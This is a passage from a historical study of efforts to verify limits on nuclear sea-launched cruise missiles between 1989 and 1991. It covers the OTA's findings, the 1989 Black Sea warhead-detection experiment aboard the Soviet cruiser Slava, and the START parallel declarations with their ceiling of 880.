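The navy was also afraid of what else the inspectors would see. Inspectors on a surface ship might learn its weak points, how the crew controlled damage and what mix of weapons it carried, and those on a submarine might learn how it kept quiet. Supporters of a limit thought these fears were exaggerated. They pointed out that START would already let Soviet inspectors count the warheads on American submarine-launched ballistic missiles.

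The comparison is useful but inexact, because a ballistic missile tube opens onto the deck, whereas on most attack submarines an inspector looking for Tomahawks would have had to enter the torpedo room. The navy's concern for its submarines therefore seems better founded than its defence of the policy on secrecy, which other governments were already challenging.

### What OTA thought the United States could monitor

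OTA reached three conclusions about treaties that would limit or ban nuclear SLCMs while allowing conventional ones:

- Monitoring "could not detect covert nuclear SLCM stockpiles or small numbers of covert deployments", but it could force a determined cheater to move such activities to clandestine facilities.
- The United States could monitor day-to-day deployments on ships at sea through a combination of measures, which might have to include shipboard inspections.
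- It would be very hard for the United States to spot a navy getting ready to load nuclear SLCMs illegally.

"Clandestine" covered both sites that the United States did not know about and known sites that the treaty did not open to inspectors.

These findings are partly consistent with Myers's view that existing technology was good enough for "adequate verification". The navy thought a limit unverifiable, but it and Myers had different limits in mind. Myers was considering a ban on deployment, which OTA thought the United States could monitor, provided it accepted Soviet inspectors on its own ships if that proved necessary. The navy was right about stocks on land, because no inspection scheme could have assured a president that the Soviets had no nuclear cruise missiles in a warehouse, or given him reliable warning that they were about to load them.

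The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) saw no plausible way to detect small illegal deployments reliably. How much this mattered depended on what a few dozen or a few hundred hidden missiles could do. OTA advised anyone worried about them to turn to other defences, such as better warning systems.

### When inspection gives away too much

The navy's fear for its submarines is an example of a wider problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments seldom agree to limit weapons that are expensive for all of them because inspectors who can confirm the absence of banned weapons also learn things that would help their own side in a war. They consider the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a government can prove its compliance by letting the other side look. A workable agreement has to reveal enough to catch cheating without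 endangering the inspected side, and sometimes no arrangement does both.

They express this in a model with two states, one that might secretly arm and one that watches it. In each period, a secret programme costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. *S* is the surplus from an agreement, meaning what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. Write *G* for how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than after being caught, and δ for the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. An agreement without inspectors can then hold only if

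δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The left side is the most that a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose, for illustration, that *k* is small enough to ignore and *G* is three times *S*. If a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the agreement can hold as long as the watching state has at least a 22 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 30 per cent, the watching state needs at least an 86 per cent chance. A weapon that a government can produce quickly therefore needs much better monitoring than one that takes years to build.

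Inspectors raise τ, which makes cheating less attractive. But if they also learn the other side's weaknesses, their own state can expect to do better in a war or an arms race, so it has less reason to keep the agreement. In the model, this reduces *S*. If the inspectors learn too much of military value, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

The trade-off can change, as it did during the INF talks. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. According to Coe and Vaynman, critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviets into a Kellogg's cereal factory. As an agreement became likely, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights, and the CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether. The two sides eventually agreed on a much narrower procedure.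 The SS-20 and SS-25 had the same first stage but different second stages, so an X-ray of a small section was enough to tell them apart without revealing the rest of the permitted missile. The Soviets still watched the procedure closely and later complained that the images were several centimetres too large.

Moscow had also changed its view of what it needed to keep secret. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Akhromeyev objected that inspections of conventional forces in Europe would expose how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions there were. The political leaders overruled him, having concluded that inspections would embarrass the generals but have little effect on the military balance.

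The trade-off is harder to avoid when a technology has more than one use. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that governments trying to limit the military uses do not want to give up the civilian ones. Between the world wars, factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so a limit on air power would have needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. Battleships took years to build, usually in open yards, and the naval treaties of the period limited them without inspections.

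The sea-launched missile's other valuable use was in conventional warfare rather than civilian industry. This worsened both sides of the trade-off, because inspectors had to look more closely to tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones, and would then have seen conventional weapons that the navy expected to use in regional wars. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could in theory have avoided having to distinguish military from civilian motor vehicles by banning both. The INF Treaty did something similar with land-based cruise missiles, where the parties gave up little by doing so.

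The argument fits the missiles at sea fairly well. Satellites could not count them, a navy could load hidden ones within hours, and a search might have exposed the secrets of the submarines that carried them. The model predicts no agreement that includes inspections under these conditions, and the two governments did not reach one. For most of the Cold War, the Americans had demanded inspections and the Soviets had refused. Washington, expecting Moscow to refuse, had sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself. These roles were reversed at sea, where Moscow pressed for a limit and the US Navy kept inspectors out.

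Coe and Vaynman's account fits stocks on land less well. They assume that inspectors with enough access could determine whether a state was complying, and they argue that inspectors could have watched every possible weapons site in Iraq. The Soviet Union was about fifty times as large, and OTA did not believe that even short-notice inspections anywhere in the country could rule out hidden missiles. A ban on stocks therefore could not have been verified, even if neither side had secrets to protect.

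Secrecy also does not explain why the two sides failed to agree on more modest checks. Random inspections on shore, during loading and unloading, would have kept Soviet inspectors off American ships, which could have met part of the navy's objection. They would have missed missiles loaded elsewhere but made it riskier to carry nuclear missiles routinely. They would not have won over the officials in Washington who, as OTA noted, opposed any limit on SLCMs.

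## The Black Sea experiment and the proposals for inspection, 1989

Some American physicists thought the two sides could verify a limit on nuclear SLCMs without giving each other's inspectors unrestricted access to their fleets. Valerie Thomas set out a detailed plan in *Verification of Limits on Long-range Nuclear SLCMs* (1989). She worked at Princeton University, in a joint project of the Federation of American Scientists and a committee of Soviet scientists. She conceded that inspectors could not rule out a secret stockpile on land, but thought they could make it much harder for a navy to take illegal missiles to sea unnoticed.

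### Thomas's scheme of tags and seals

Thomas compared three levels of inspection. In the lightest, the two governments would exchange figures on the missiles they had built and deployed, and check those figures with satellites. That might have satisfied the United States for a while, because the Soviet long-range missiles were all nuclear and only a few submarines carried them. But the Soviet Union would have had no direct way to check that some 3,000 supposedly conventional Tomahawks did not have nuclear warheads.

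The most intensive level of inspection was close to what the Soviets had proposed in 1988. Inspectors would watch the gates of missile factories and of sites where warheads were fitted, check every loading in port and visit suspect sites on demand. In the United States this would have covered two factories, 16 naval weapons facilities and about 200 ships and submarines. Fewer than ten Soviet submarines were reported to carry the SS-N-21.

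Thomas preferred a level in between, with inspectors at factories and maintenance depots but not on ships or at naval bases. The plan relied on a routine the US Navy already had. Every Tomahawk went back to its manufacturer for maintenance about every three years, either to General Dynamics in San Diego or to McDonnell Douglas in Titusville, Florida, so Soviet inspectors would have needed to be in only two places. The plan had five steps:

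1. Each government declares how many SLCMs it has and how many each vessel carries, possibly without saying which are nuclear.
2. Inspectors check new missiles at the factory and older ones at their next maintenance. They attach a tag to each missile or its canister, and seal the canisters of the conventional ones.
3. The missiles go to sea, where nobody inspects them.
4. When a missile comes back, inspectors check the tag and the seal, confirm that the warhead is of the declared type, and reseal the canister after maintenance.
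5. Inspectors watch the destruction of any missiles that a side has to give up.

After three years every declared missile would have a tag, and an untagged one found anywhere would be evidence of cheating.

A tag is a mark that nobody can forge or move to another missile. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, had made one from clear plastic mixed with particles of a shiny iron mineral. Each tag reflects light in its own pattern, which changes with the angle of the lamp, so an inspector could photograph it and compare the picture with one on file. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a canister. The International Atomic Energy Agency already used fibre-optic seals to guard nuclear material. OTA nevertheless called the technology relatively immature. Only the reflective tag had been tested by a team trying to defeat it, and seals for cruise missile canisters were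 at an early stage. START's negotiators had considered tags for mobile ballistic missiles but dropped the idea.

American nuclear Tomahawks left the factory without their warheads, which naval weapons facilities fitted later, so a radiation detector at the factory gate could not have distinguished them from conventional ones. Thomas therefore proposed scanning and sealing every missile declared conventional and tagging all the others as nuclear from the start. To make a sealed missile nuclear, a navy would have had to break the seal and replace the front third of the missile at a depot that no inspector visited.

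A government that built extra missiles in secret would have had to keep its tagged and untagged missiles apart. Thomas suggested letting inspectors demand visits to plants that made similar products, such as drones and air-launched missiles, where an illegal production line would attract the least notice. American air-launched missiles could not stand in for Tomahawks because they were 69 centimetres wide, too wide for a 53-centimetre torpedo tube. The Soviet ones might have fitted, so she wanted compatible limits on air-launched and sea-launched missiles.

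The plan is weakest at sea. Thomas admitted that a navy could carry untagged missiles and never send them to a declared depot, but she still preferred this plan because it offered considerable assurance without unduly burdensome inspections.

### Inspecting a ship from its deck

Thomas's preferred plan kept inspectors off ships, but three other physicists, Lewis, Ride and Townsend, argued that ship visits would be much less of a burden than navies feared. Their *A Proposal for a Ban on Nuclear SLCMs of All Ranges* (1989) called for abolishing the nuclear missiles altogether. That November, their *Science* article, *Dispelling myths about verification of sea-launched cruise missiles*, used the same ban to show how verification might work. Under a total ban, inspectors would not have had to count the missiles, as a ceiling required. OTA later pointed out another advantage, which was that neither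 side would have legal SLCM warheads whose design it needed to protect.

Under the proposal, inspectors would first scan each missile with high-energy rays at a special facility on land, confirm that its warhead was conventional and give the missile a "fingerprint", which they could later check quickly on board. John Townsend, who had toured several classes of American warship, told the Los Angeles Times in *Difficulty of Warhead Detection Is Disputed* that the ships' design made verification easy. He said the missiles were too large to move about below decks, so inspectors could find almost all of them by standing near the launchers.

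Parmentola (1990), in *Using Shipboard Inspections to Monitor Limits on SLCMs*, reported that the decks of American frigates, cruisers, destroyers and battleships were about 10 to 12 feet (3 to 3.7 metres) apart, too close for a crew to turn a Tomahawk upright and pass it up. None of these ships had a lift big enough to take one. Inspectors would therefore need to look into a few vertical shafts and large compartments, such as the helicopter hangar. Even the crane in the ships' vertical launchers could not lift a Tomahawk in its canister, so a stronger crane would arouse suspicion.

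Ammunition ships and aircraft carriers were harder to inspect. They had no Tomahawk launchers, but they could carry hidden missiles and, in a calm sea, pass them to other ships. A carrier had more than 4,000 compartments, and Parmentola thought a thorough search would take 200 people one day. But probably only about 200 of the compartments were suitable for missiles, which would shorten the search.

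This is a good answer to the claim that inspectors would have to search whole warships, but it is less convincing for the torpedo rooms of attack submarines. Parmentola thought inspectors could search them without learning anything sensitive, citing experience with public visits in port, but trained Soviet inspectors would presumably notice more than members of the public.

### Who arranged the experiment

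All these schemes required a way to tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one without opening the missile. The two governments had agreed at the Washington summit in December 1987 to carry out joint experiments on verifying SLCM limits, but by 1989 they had done none. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental organisation, arranged one instead with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

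Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, gives the history from the American side. He was a senior scientist at the NRDC and had already worked with Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy who advised Gorbachev on science, to set up earthquake monitors around the two countries' nuclear test sites. They settled on the warhead project in April 1988, on a flight back from Nevada. Soviet scientists disagreed about how far away a detector could work. The head of one institute claimed kilometres, while a joint American and Soviet study estimated tens of metres. Before spending $70,000 on detectors, Cochran asked Velikhov to assure him that they would get a real warhead. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, heard from a Soviet weapons designer that Gorbachev himself had ordered the navy to provide one, over the designer's strenuous objections.

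The American government opposed the experiment. Officials feared it would set a precedent for Soviet visits to American warships, which would compromise the secrecy the navy was trying to protect.

On 5 July 1989 the scientists boarded the cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta. The Soviet navy had emptied all but one of the ship's 16 SS-N-12 launch tubes, leaving only the forward outer tube on the starboard side loaded. The SS-N-12 was an anti-ship missile about twice as long as a Tomahawk, with a range of about 550 kilometres, just short of the 600-kilometre line. The observers included the chief Soviet arms negotiator, three American congressmen and several reporters, and Cochran recalls that the KGB was "well represented".

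### Why a warhead is detectable

Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and their decay can't be stopped. When an unstable nucleus decays, it often leaves behind a nucleus with excess energy, which it releases as a gamma ray, a very energetic form of light. The energy of the gamma ray depends on the kind of nucleus. Uranium-235, an essential ingredient of many nuclear weapons, emits strongly at 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV), and plutonium-239 at 414 keV. A detector that measures these energies precisely enough can identify the material, much as a chemist can identify a metal from the colour it gives a flame. Germanium crystals are precise enough to do this, while sodium iodide crystals are easier to make large but blur neighbouring energies together.

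The plutonium in weapons also emits neutrons, because it contains a few per cent of plutonium-240, an isotope whose nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. The natural background of neutrons usually varies less than that of gamma rays, which makes a faint source easier to detect.

Shielding absorbs the radiation before it reaches the detector. Dense metals such as tungsten stop gamma rays and light materials stop neutrons, so hiding a warhead from both kinds of detector would require both kinds of shield. Thomas thought people could hide a shielded warhead in a ship, a room or even a large box, but would find it difficult to fit the shielding inside a missile canister. OTA added that shielding inside the missile itself would make it too heavy to fly.

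### What the American detector found

The scientists used seven kinds of detector.

| Detector | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High-purity germanium (American) | On the launch tube | Identified uranium and plutonium |
| Lithium-drifted germanium (Soviet) | On the launch tube | Similar measurements, but less precise |
| Portable sodium iodide (American) | Aboard *Slava* | Added nothing to the germanium results |
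| Portable sodium iodide (Soviet) | Aboard *Slava* | Added nothing to the germanium results |
| Large sodium iodide array (Soviet) | On a vessel passing alongside | Missed the warhead |
| Sodium iodide gamma-ray telescope (Soviet) | On a truck ashore | Missed the warhead |
| Helium-3 neutron counters (Soviet) | In two helicopters | Detected the warhead from about 30 and 76 metres |

The Soviet hosts said the telescope had located the warhead from 40 feet (12 metres) a few days earlier, when the ship was in port at Sevastopol. At Yalta the telescope was much farther from the ship. The array on the passing vessel picked up radiation from the cruiser's steel but could not distinguish the warhead's radiation from it.

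Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) reported the main American results in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*. They placed the germanium detector on the tube, 73 centimetres from the centre of the warhead, and counted for about 24 minutes. Other accounts give 10 or 20 minutes. According to Cochran's later history, the hosts allowed ten minutes and a KGB officer stood over the Americans to enforce the limit, but Cochran and Steve Fetter slipped in some "setup and calibration" periods first, which probably explains the difference.

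The detector recorded 393 gamma rays per second above the warhead, 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the deck about 30 metres away. The spectrum, which shows how many gamma rays arrived at each energy, had clear peaks for uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

To work out how far away the warhead would still have been detectable, the team used the fact that radiation weakens with the square of the distance. If a detector at distance *r* records *C* counts a second, of which *B* are background, the greatest distance at which it could find the warhead is

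*r*max = *r* √[(*C* − *B*) / (*C*min − *B*)]

where *C*min is the lowest count that an inspector would treat as a sign of a warhead. The team estimated the background on the tube at 22 counts a second. If the inspector waits for a count twice as high as that, the formula gives 0.73 × √(371/22), or about 3 metres. With a perfectly even background, ten minutes of counting could have revealed the warhead from 13 to 20 metres. But the background varied by about a factor of two over 30 metres of the same ship, which cut the realistic range to between 2 and 5 metres. A larger detector or a longer count would not have helped.

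Looking for radiation at particular energies is more reliable, because it avoids confusing a warhead with other radioactive objects on a warship, such as depleted-uranium ammunition. Fetter and colleagues calculated that ten minutes of counting could identify both uranium-235 and plutonium-239 from 4 metres above the tube. From the side, the range fell to 3 metres for plutonium and 1.5 metres for uranium. An inspector therefore had to know where the launcher was and get close to it.

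### The helicopters

The Soviet neutron detectors had a total area of 2.5 square metres, compared with 27 square centimetres for the American germanium crystal. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990) described the system, which they called Sovietnik, in *The Black Sea Experiment*. A helicopter flew slowly past the ship while its instruments recorded neutrons, distance and video. The operators then divided the ship into ten zones along its length and looked for any where the neutron count exceeded the background by more than three standard deviations, which would seldom happen by chance.

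From about 30 metres, the zone with the loaded tube gave 6.87 counts a second above the background, against a threshold of 2.49. This result was clear after about ten seconds of counting, although another zone was also slightly above its threshold.

The flight at 76 metres is weaker evidence. The excess was 2.92, just above the threshold of 2.73, and chance may have contributed to it. A source that produced 6.87 counts at 30 metres should have produced only about one at 76, and *The Black Sea Experiment*, by Fetter and von Hippel, gives a signal of about one neutron a second for that distance. Belyaev and colleagues said the system could detect a single warhead from 100 to 150 metres. These two flights don't establish that claim, though a helicopter that hovered for longer might do better than one flying past.

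The Soviets also said they had been using the system to inspect NATO ships since 1978. They said they had detected nuclear weapons on some American ships in the Mediterranean, and they listed the aircraft carrier *America* and the destroyer *Barry* among the ships inspected. Cochran later heard at the Kurchatov Institute, which developed the system, that it could count unshielded warheads in launchers on deck to within one. If these claims are right, the US Navy's refusal to confirm or deny the presence of nuclear weapons hid less from Moscow than from the public in the ports its ships visited.

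### What a spectrum shows about the design

A detailed gamma-ray spectrum can show what a warhead is made of and how it is built, as well as whether it is present. The Americans had expected a shell of uranium-238 to hide most of the radiation from the uranium-235, but they found a strong uranium-235 signal. Its 186 keV gamma rays travel only about a third of a millimetre through uranium on average, so there could be almost no heavy metal outside the enriched uranium. The spectrum also showed traces of uranium-232, which forms in reactors, and the Americans concluded that the Soviet Union had made warheads with uranium recovered from reactor fuel.

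Fetter and colleagues tested whether anyone could also work out the warhead's construction from the measurement. They built mathematical models with different amounts and thicknesses of material and found that many combinations fitted the data, including plutonium masses anywhere from 3 to 6 kilograms. They concluded that such a measurement could not reveal sensitive design details if inspectors took it in only a few places and for less than an hour.

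That conclusion was too strong. Cochran reports that scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American warheads, compared the published spectrum with their library of designs. He was told they had identified a two-stage weapon that relied on highly enriched uranium. Analysts who already know how warheads work can learn much more from a spectrum than those who don't. Cochran did not think the identification harmed Soviet security, but Russian weapons laboratories disputed his team's claim that the measurement was harmless.

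In *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start*, Cochran had proposed a remedy in 1989, a detector that would record only whether a few chosen gamma-ray energies were present and discard the rest. The INF Treaty of 1987 offered a precedent for limited measurements. Under it, American inspectors could measure neutrons from a missile at a former SS-20 base to confirm that it was a permitted SS-25 with one warhead and not a banned SS-20 with three.

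Physicists are still working on the same problem. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an experiment in which a beam of neutrons passed through metal plates. Uranium nuclei absorb neutrons of particular energies, and a neutron's energy determines how quickly it reaches the detector. By counting only the neutrons that arrived within two short intervals, the experimenters could distinguish highly enriched uranium, which represented a genuine warhead, from depleted uranium, which represented a fake. The plates were much simpler than a warhead, so experimenters still have to show that the method can keep a real warhead's design secret.

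### What the test left open

American and Soviet scientists met in Moscow two days after the experiment and again in Washington that December. They agreed that high-resolution gamma-ray detectors and the helicopter system could both find an SS-N-12 as the Soviet navy normally deployed it. They also agreed that these methods would be very unlikely to find a warhead that was shielded, near a nuclear reactor, or made without the isotopes of uranium and plutonium that emit the most penetrating radiation. The limitation near reactors mattered because the attack submarines that carried Tomahawks were nuclear-powered.

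The *Slava* was an easy case. The missile was above deck in an unshielded tube, and the Soviets told the Americans where to put the detector. Nobody tried to hide the warhead or find one in an unknown place, and the experiment included only one warhead design. OTA thought the results were what researchers had expected. It thought the harder questions were whether a cheater could build a warhead that emitted less radiation or keep warheads below deck during an inspection, and whether the two sides would accept a serious search with instruments they both trusted.

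The experimenters had answers to some of these objections. Fetter and colleagues noted that there was room for a layer of tungsten inside the launch tube, but that inspectors could detect it by looking or by passing gamma rays through the tube. Moving the whole missile below deck did not appear possible on the *Slava* without a crane from another ship. A crew might in theory remove the warhead, hide it in a shielded box and put it back later, but doing this at sea would have seriously compromised the reliability of an American SLCM.

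Cochran accepted that no single tool was foolproof and wanted to combine several. Detectors on shore would scan the missiles before loading, tags and seals would protect the canisters and launchers, and inspectors with portable detectors would make occasional checks on board. These measures would not find warheads stored in a warehouse. Cochran answered that objection with a political proposal under which both sides could move the nuclear weapons on their surface ships into storage ashore for two to five years and run joint experiments in the meantime. If one side began returning the weapons to its ships, the other could do the same.

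General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, rejected the idea in a letter of 11 December 1989. He wrote that storing the weapons ashore did not fit the way the navy operated, and that loading them in a crisis could send an exaggerated signal. He added that nobody had yet found an effective way to verify limits, so the United States preferred a non-binding declaration. Better detectors might eventually have met the objection about verification, but they could not have met the other two.

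### Later tests of verifying absence

More recent work has concentrated on the easier task of confirming that a place contains no nuclear weapons. Podvig (2023), in *Verifying the Absence of Nuclear Weapons*, expects that one of the first steps towards disarmament will be to separate warheads from their missiles and aircraft. Governments would move the warheads to central stores, and inspectors would check that none remained at certain other sites. UNIDIR's *Nuclear Disarmament Verification in Practice* points out that these checks do not require access to sensitive information. If the inspected objects are not weapons, there is no warhead design to protect.

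On 8 March 2023, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) staged a mock inspection of a nuclear weapons store at a former air-defence site near Menzingen in Switzerland. The Swiss Army, Princeton University and two other organisations helped to run it under a model set of rules, according to UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment. Summary* (2023). Inspectors toured the site with their hosts. The team used neutron and gamma-ray measurements to confirm that selected items were not nuclear (Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe*, 2023).

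The organisers also addressed OTA's concern that hosts could move things before a short-notice visit, while the inspectors were travelling. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Partners with UNIDIR on Menzingen Verification Experiment* reports that analysts used commercial satellite pictures to check that nobody removed anything before the team arrived. They also compared the pictures with the hosts' diagram of the site.

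Menzingen was mainly a test of procedure, with cooperative hosts and a site the inspectors already knew about. In October 2026, *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* examined a related problem, how to verify the 1967 treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Active interrogation means firing radiation at an object and measuring what comes back, instead of measuring only what the object emits on its own.

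Verifying that nuclear SLCMs were absent would have suited a ban on deploying them better than it suited a limit on their number, but it would not have addressed the US Navy's fears for its submarines or identified which warehouses inspectors should visit.

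## The parallel declarations, 1990–1991

The physicists started from a strict limit on nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs) and worked out how inspectors could verify it. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) also compared several kinds of limit, some of which would have needed much less verification. OTA finished its study in July 1991, a year after the two governments had agreed to make parallel declarations outside the START treaty, but its comparison still gives a good idea of what they could have done instead.

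### Four limits and their costs

OTA looked most closely at a complete ban on nuclear SLCMs, partly because it thought such a ban might interest both sides. The United States would have lost TLAM-N, and the Soviet Union its nuclear anti-ship missiles. OTA thought anti-ship weapons were the greatest short-term threat from Soviet SLCMs. But a complete ban would also have needed the most inspection, and hidden stocks could still have survived.

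A ban only on nuclear missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres would have covered just TLAM-N and the Soviet SS-N-21, provided Washington accepted Moscow's range figures for its other missiles. The US Navy could have kept its conventional Tomahawks, but its ships would still have faced nuclear anti-ship missiles. Inspection would have been about as hard as under a complete ban, and a cheater would have had two new options, extending the range of a permitted missile or aiming anti-ship missiles at targets on land.

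During the START talks, some American analysts proposed removing nuclear SLCMs from surface ships and allowing them only on declared submarines. This would not have required inspections of submarines, missile factories or stores, because nuclear missiles would have been legal in all of them. A navy that could legally put its missiles on submarines would also have had less reason to hide a few on ships. Supporters argued that in a crisis the two surface fleets would probably meet, and that commanders might feel pressure to use their nuclear weapons before losing them. They added that ships assigned nuclear weapons needed extra security and maintenance crew even when the weapons were not on board.

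Opponents replied that many Soviet anti-ship missiles came in nuclear and conventional versions that fitted the same launchers, so the Soviet fleet could have rearmed quickly. The ban would also have affected the two navies differently, because only the U.S. Navy had nuclear land-attack missiles on surface ships.

A fourth possibility was to limit launchers, as earlier treaties had done for ballistic missiles. Satellites could have counted them, but the launchers that fired Tomahawks also fired the weapons that ships used to defend themselves. Any limit low enough to meaningfully restrict nuclear missiles would also have weakened the fleet's defences. A cheater might also have fired missiles from improvised launchers, since a Tomahawk in its canister needed little outside support. OTA noted that one could dismiss this risk because no navy operates that way, or reply that a determined cheater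 would change how it operated.

### An attribution rule for ships

OTA's fifth alternative would have treated ships much as START treated bombers. Each class of ship or submarine able to fire the missiles would have counted as carrying a fixed number of nuclear SLCMs. The two governments would have exchanged lists of their vessels, which they could have checked by satellite with high confidence. The missiles could have counted towards a future limit on all nuclear warheads or towards a separate limit.

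The amount of checking such a rule required would have depended on what the fixed number meant. If the number was used only for counting, a ship could carry more or fewer missiles than the rule assigned to it. Each side's total would be the number of vessels in each class multiplied by the number assigned to that class, so nobody would need to look inside a launcher. If the number was a ceiling for each ship, satellites alone could not have shown whether the navy was complying. Inspectors on board could have, but the main purpose of the rule was to avoid such inspections.

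OTA saw no simple way to choose how many missiles to count per vessel, because the same launchers held so many other weapons. The American figures suggest that four would have been a fair average. At the time of OTA's study, 90 American ships and submarines could fire Tomahawks. At four each, they would have counted as 360 missiles, close to the 350 to 367 TLAM-Ns the navy had acquired. The navy planned to increase the fleet to about 189 such vessels, which would have counted as 756 missiles, close to the 758 TLAM-Ns in its original plan.

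The rule was weak because a ship could have carried far more nuclear missiles than the number assigned to it. A vertical launcher on an American cruiser or destroyer had 61 usable cells, and under the looser version the United States could have filled them all with nuclear missiles while counting only four. START accepted a similar undercount for bombers.

Verification therefore does not explain why the two governments did without an attribution rule. A better explanation is that the rule would have forced the United States to give up more warheads on other systems. If SLCMs had counted towards START's 6,000 warheads, each missile attributed to a vessel would have displaced a warhead on a ballistic missile or bomber. At four missiles per vessel, the United States would have given up 360 of those warheads. The Soviet Union, with fewer than ten submarines reported to carry the SS-N-21, would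 have given up fewer than 40, unless the rule also covered the many other submarines that could have been adapted to fire it.

A separate ceiling for SLCMs would have avoided that drawback, but it would still have put the missiles into a treaty on strategic arms, and Washington insisted that they were not strategic. Some American officials also opposed any limit on them. An attribution rule would have been useful mainly later. OTA expected that any deep cuts in strategic weapons would probably require an explicit agreement covering SLCMs, and the rule would have provided a way to count the missiles.

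### The joint statement of June 1990

By the time OTA finished its study, the two presidents had already chosen a looser arrangement. On 1 June 1990, less than two weeks after Baker and Shevardnadze settled the range of air-launched missiles in Moscow, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev issued a joint statement in Washington. It lists the main provisions they had agreed for START (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). Its paragraph on SLCMs begins by stating that they "will not be constrained in the START Treaty".

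Each government would instead give the other a declaration of its policy on nuclear SLCMs. Every year it would also declare the maximum number of long-range nuclear SLCMs it planned to deploy in each of the next five years, and no figure could exceed 880. These declarations would be "politically binding". The presidents also repeated the December 1987 promise to keep looking for "mutually acceptable and effective methods of verification".

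The two sides compromised more on form than on numbers. Moscow gave up the legally binding limit it had demanded, and Washington accepted a numerical ceiling on missiles that it had refused to limit in the treaty. The arrangement was unusual. The rest of the statement promised twelve kinds of on-site inspection and called START's verification provisions the most thorough ever negotiated, but none of these measures would apply to SLCMs.

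The presidents hoped to have the treaty ready for signature by the end of 1990. It took seven months longer, mainly because of disputes over other weapons.

### The text of the declarations

On 31 July 1991, the day START was signed, the American Secretary of State and the Soviet foreign minister exchanged their declarations in Moscow. *Joint Statements* (1991) gives both texts, which are identical apart from the names of the countries, so each government was making a unilateral promise in words it had negotiated with the other. The American text has eleven short, unnumbered paragraphs, which the US government explained to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*.

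Under the first two, each government would make yearly declarations for as long as START lasted, on the understanding that the other did the same. The first declarations were due on the day the treaty came into force, which turned out to be in 1994, after both navies had taken the missiles off their ships.

Every year, each government would state the maximum number of nuclear SLCMs it planned to have deployed in each of the following five years, up to a fixed limit of 880. The two sides agreed on the wording, a single sentence with blanks for the year and the number. A government could revise its figures from one year to the next. In the analysis's example, if the United States declared in 1992 that it would deploy 300 missiles in 1994, its 1993 declaration could raise or lower that figure.

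The fifth and sixth paragraphs narrow the subject to nuclear missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. In the seventh, each side promises to tell the other, in confidence, which types of ship and submarine could carry them. "Type" means a particular class, so the United States would have to name the Los Angeles-class submarine or the Arleigh Burke-class destroyer instead of just listing "attack submarine" or "destroyer". An analyst with satellite photographs could have used this information to work out which vessels to count, but not how many missiles each one carried.

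The eighth paragraph bans the production and deployment of any SLCM with two or more nuclear weapons. This wording is broader than that of the 1990 joint statement, which referred only to multiple *independently targetable* warheads. According to the analysis, the ban applied to missiles of every range. Neither side had such a missile and the United States did not plan to build one, so the ban required no change in American plans. But it prevented either side from getting around the ceiling on missiles by putting several warheads on each one.

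The ninth paragraph repeats the invitation to the other side to make comparable declarations and allows for "cooperative measures" if the two governments later agree on any. The eleventh repeats the promise to keep seeking verification methods.

Washington had read this promise narrowly. The analysis says that the United States would "reassess (though not necessarily change)" its position if somebody found an effective method. It adds that nobody had found one and that the two governments were not discussing the matter. By then the physicists had published several methods that might have made cheating harder, so in practice Washington could decide what counted as "effective".

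### The shorter-range missiles

The tenth paragraph, on missiles with ranges between 300 and 600 kilometres, resulted from a separate dispute. The United States wanted the yearly declarations to include missiles with ranges below 600 kilometres, because a Soviet ship or submarine could fire them at targets on the American coast. The Soviets had many such missiles and cited the SALT II protocol as a precedent for the 600-kilometre line. The two sides agreed instead to tell each other every year, in confidence, how many nuclear missiles with ranges between 300 and 600 kilometres they had deployed. These missiles did not count towards the 880 limit.

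The wording was reciprocal, but only the Soviet Union had nuclear SLCMs with these ranges. The United States would therefore have reported zero every year and received a Soviet number in return. The Soviet declarations would have covered the SS-N-12, the type of missile American physicists had measured aboard the *Slava*.

The declarations therefore treated missiles differently according to their range and warhead:

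| Missile | What each government promised |
|---|---|
| Nuclear, range above 600 km | A yearly declaration of planned deployments, never above 880 |
| Nuclear, range of 300 to 600 km | The number deployed, reported yearly in confidence, with no ceiling |
| Nuclear, range below 300 km | Nothing about numbers |
| Conventional, any range | Nothing |

### What the ceiling left out

The limit of 880 applied only to missiles aboard ships and submarines, whether at sea or in port. A government could still produce and store any number of missiles and develop new types. Because crews could load ships in port within hours, a government could have stockpiled 2,000 nuclear SLCMs, for example, and stayed within its commitment until it loaded more than 880.

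START put stricter limits on mobile intercontinental missiles, which were also easy to hide. A side with many spares could have used them to enlarge its force in a crisis, so the treaty limited spare missiles for mobile launchers as well as deployed ones. American intelligence still doubted that it could check the spares. Neither government promised to limit its spare SLCMs or even to report how many it had.

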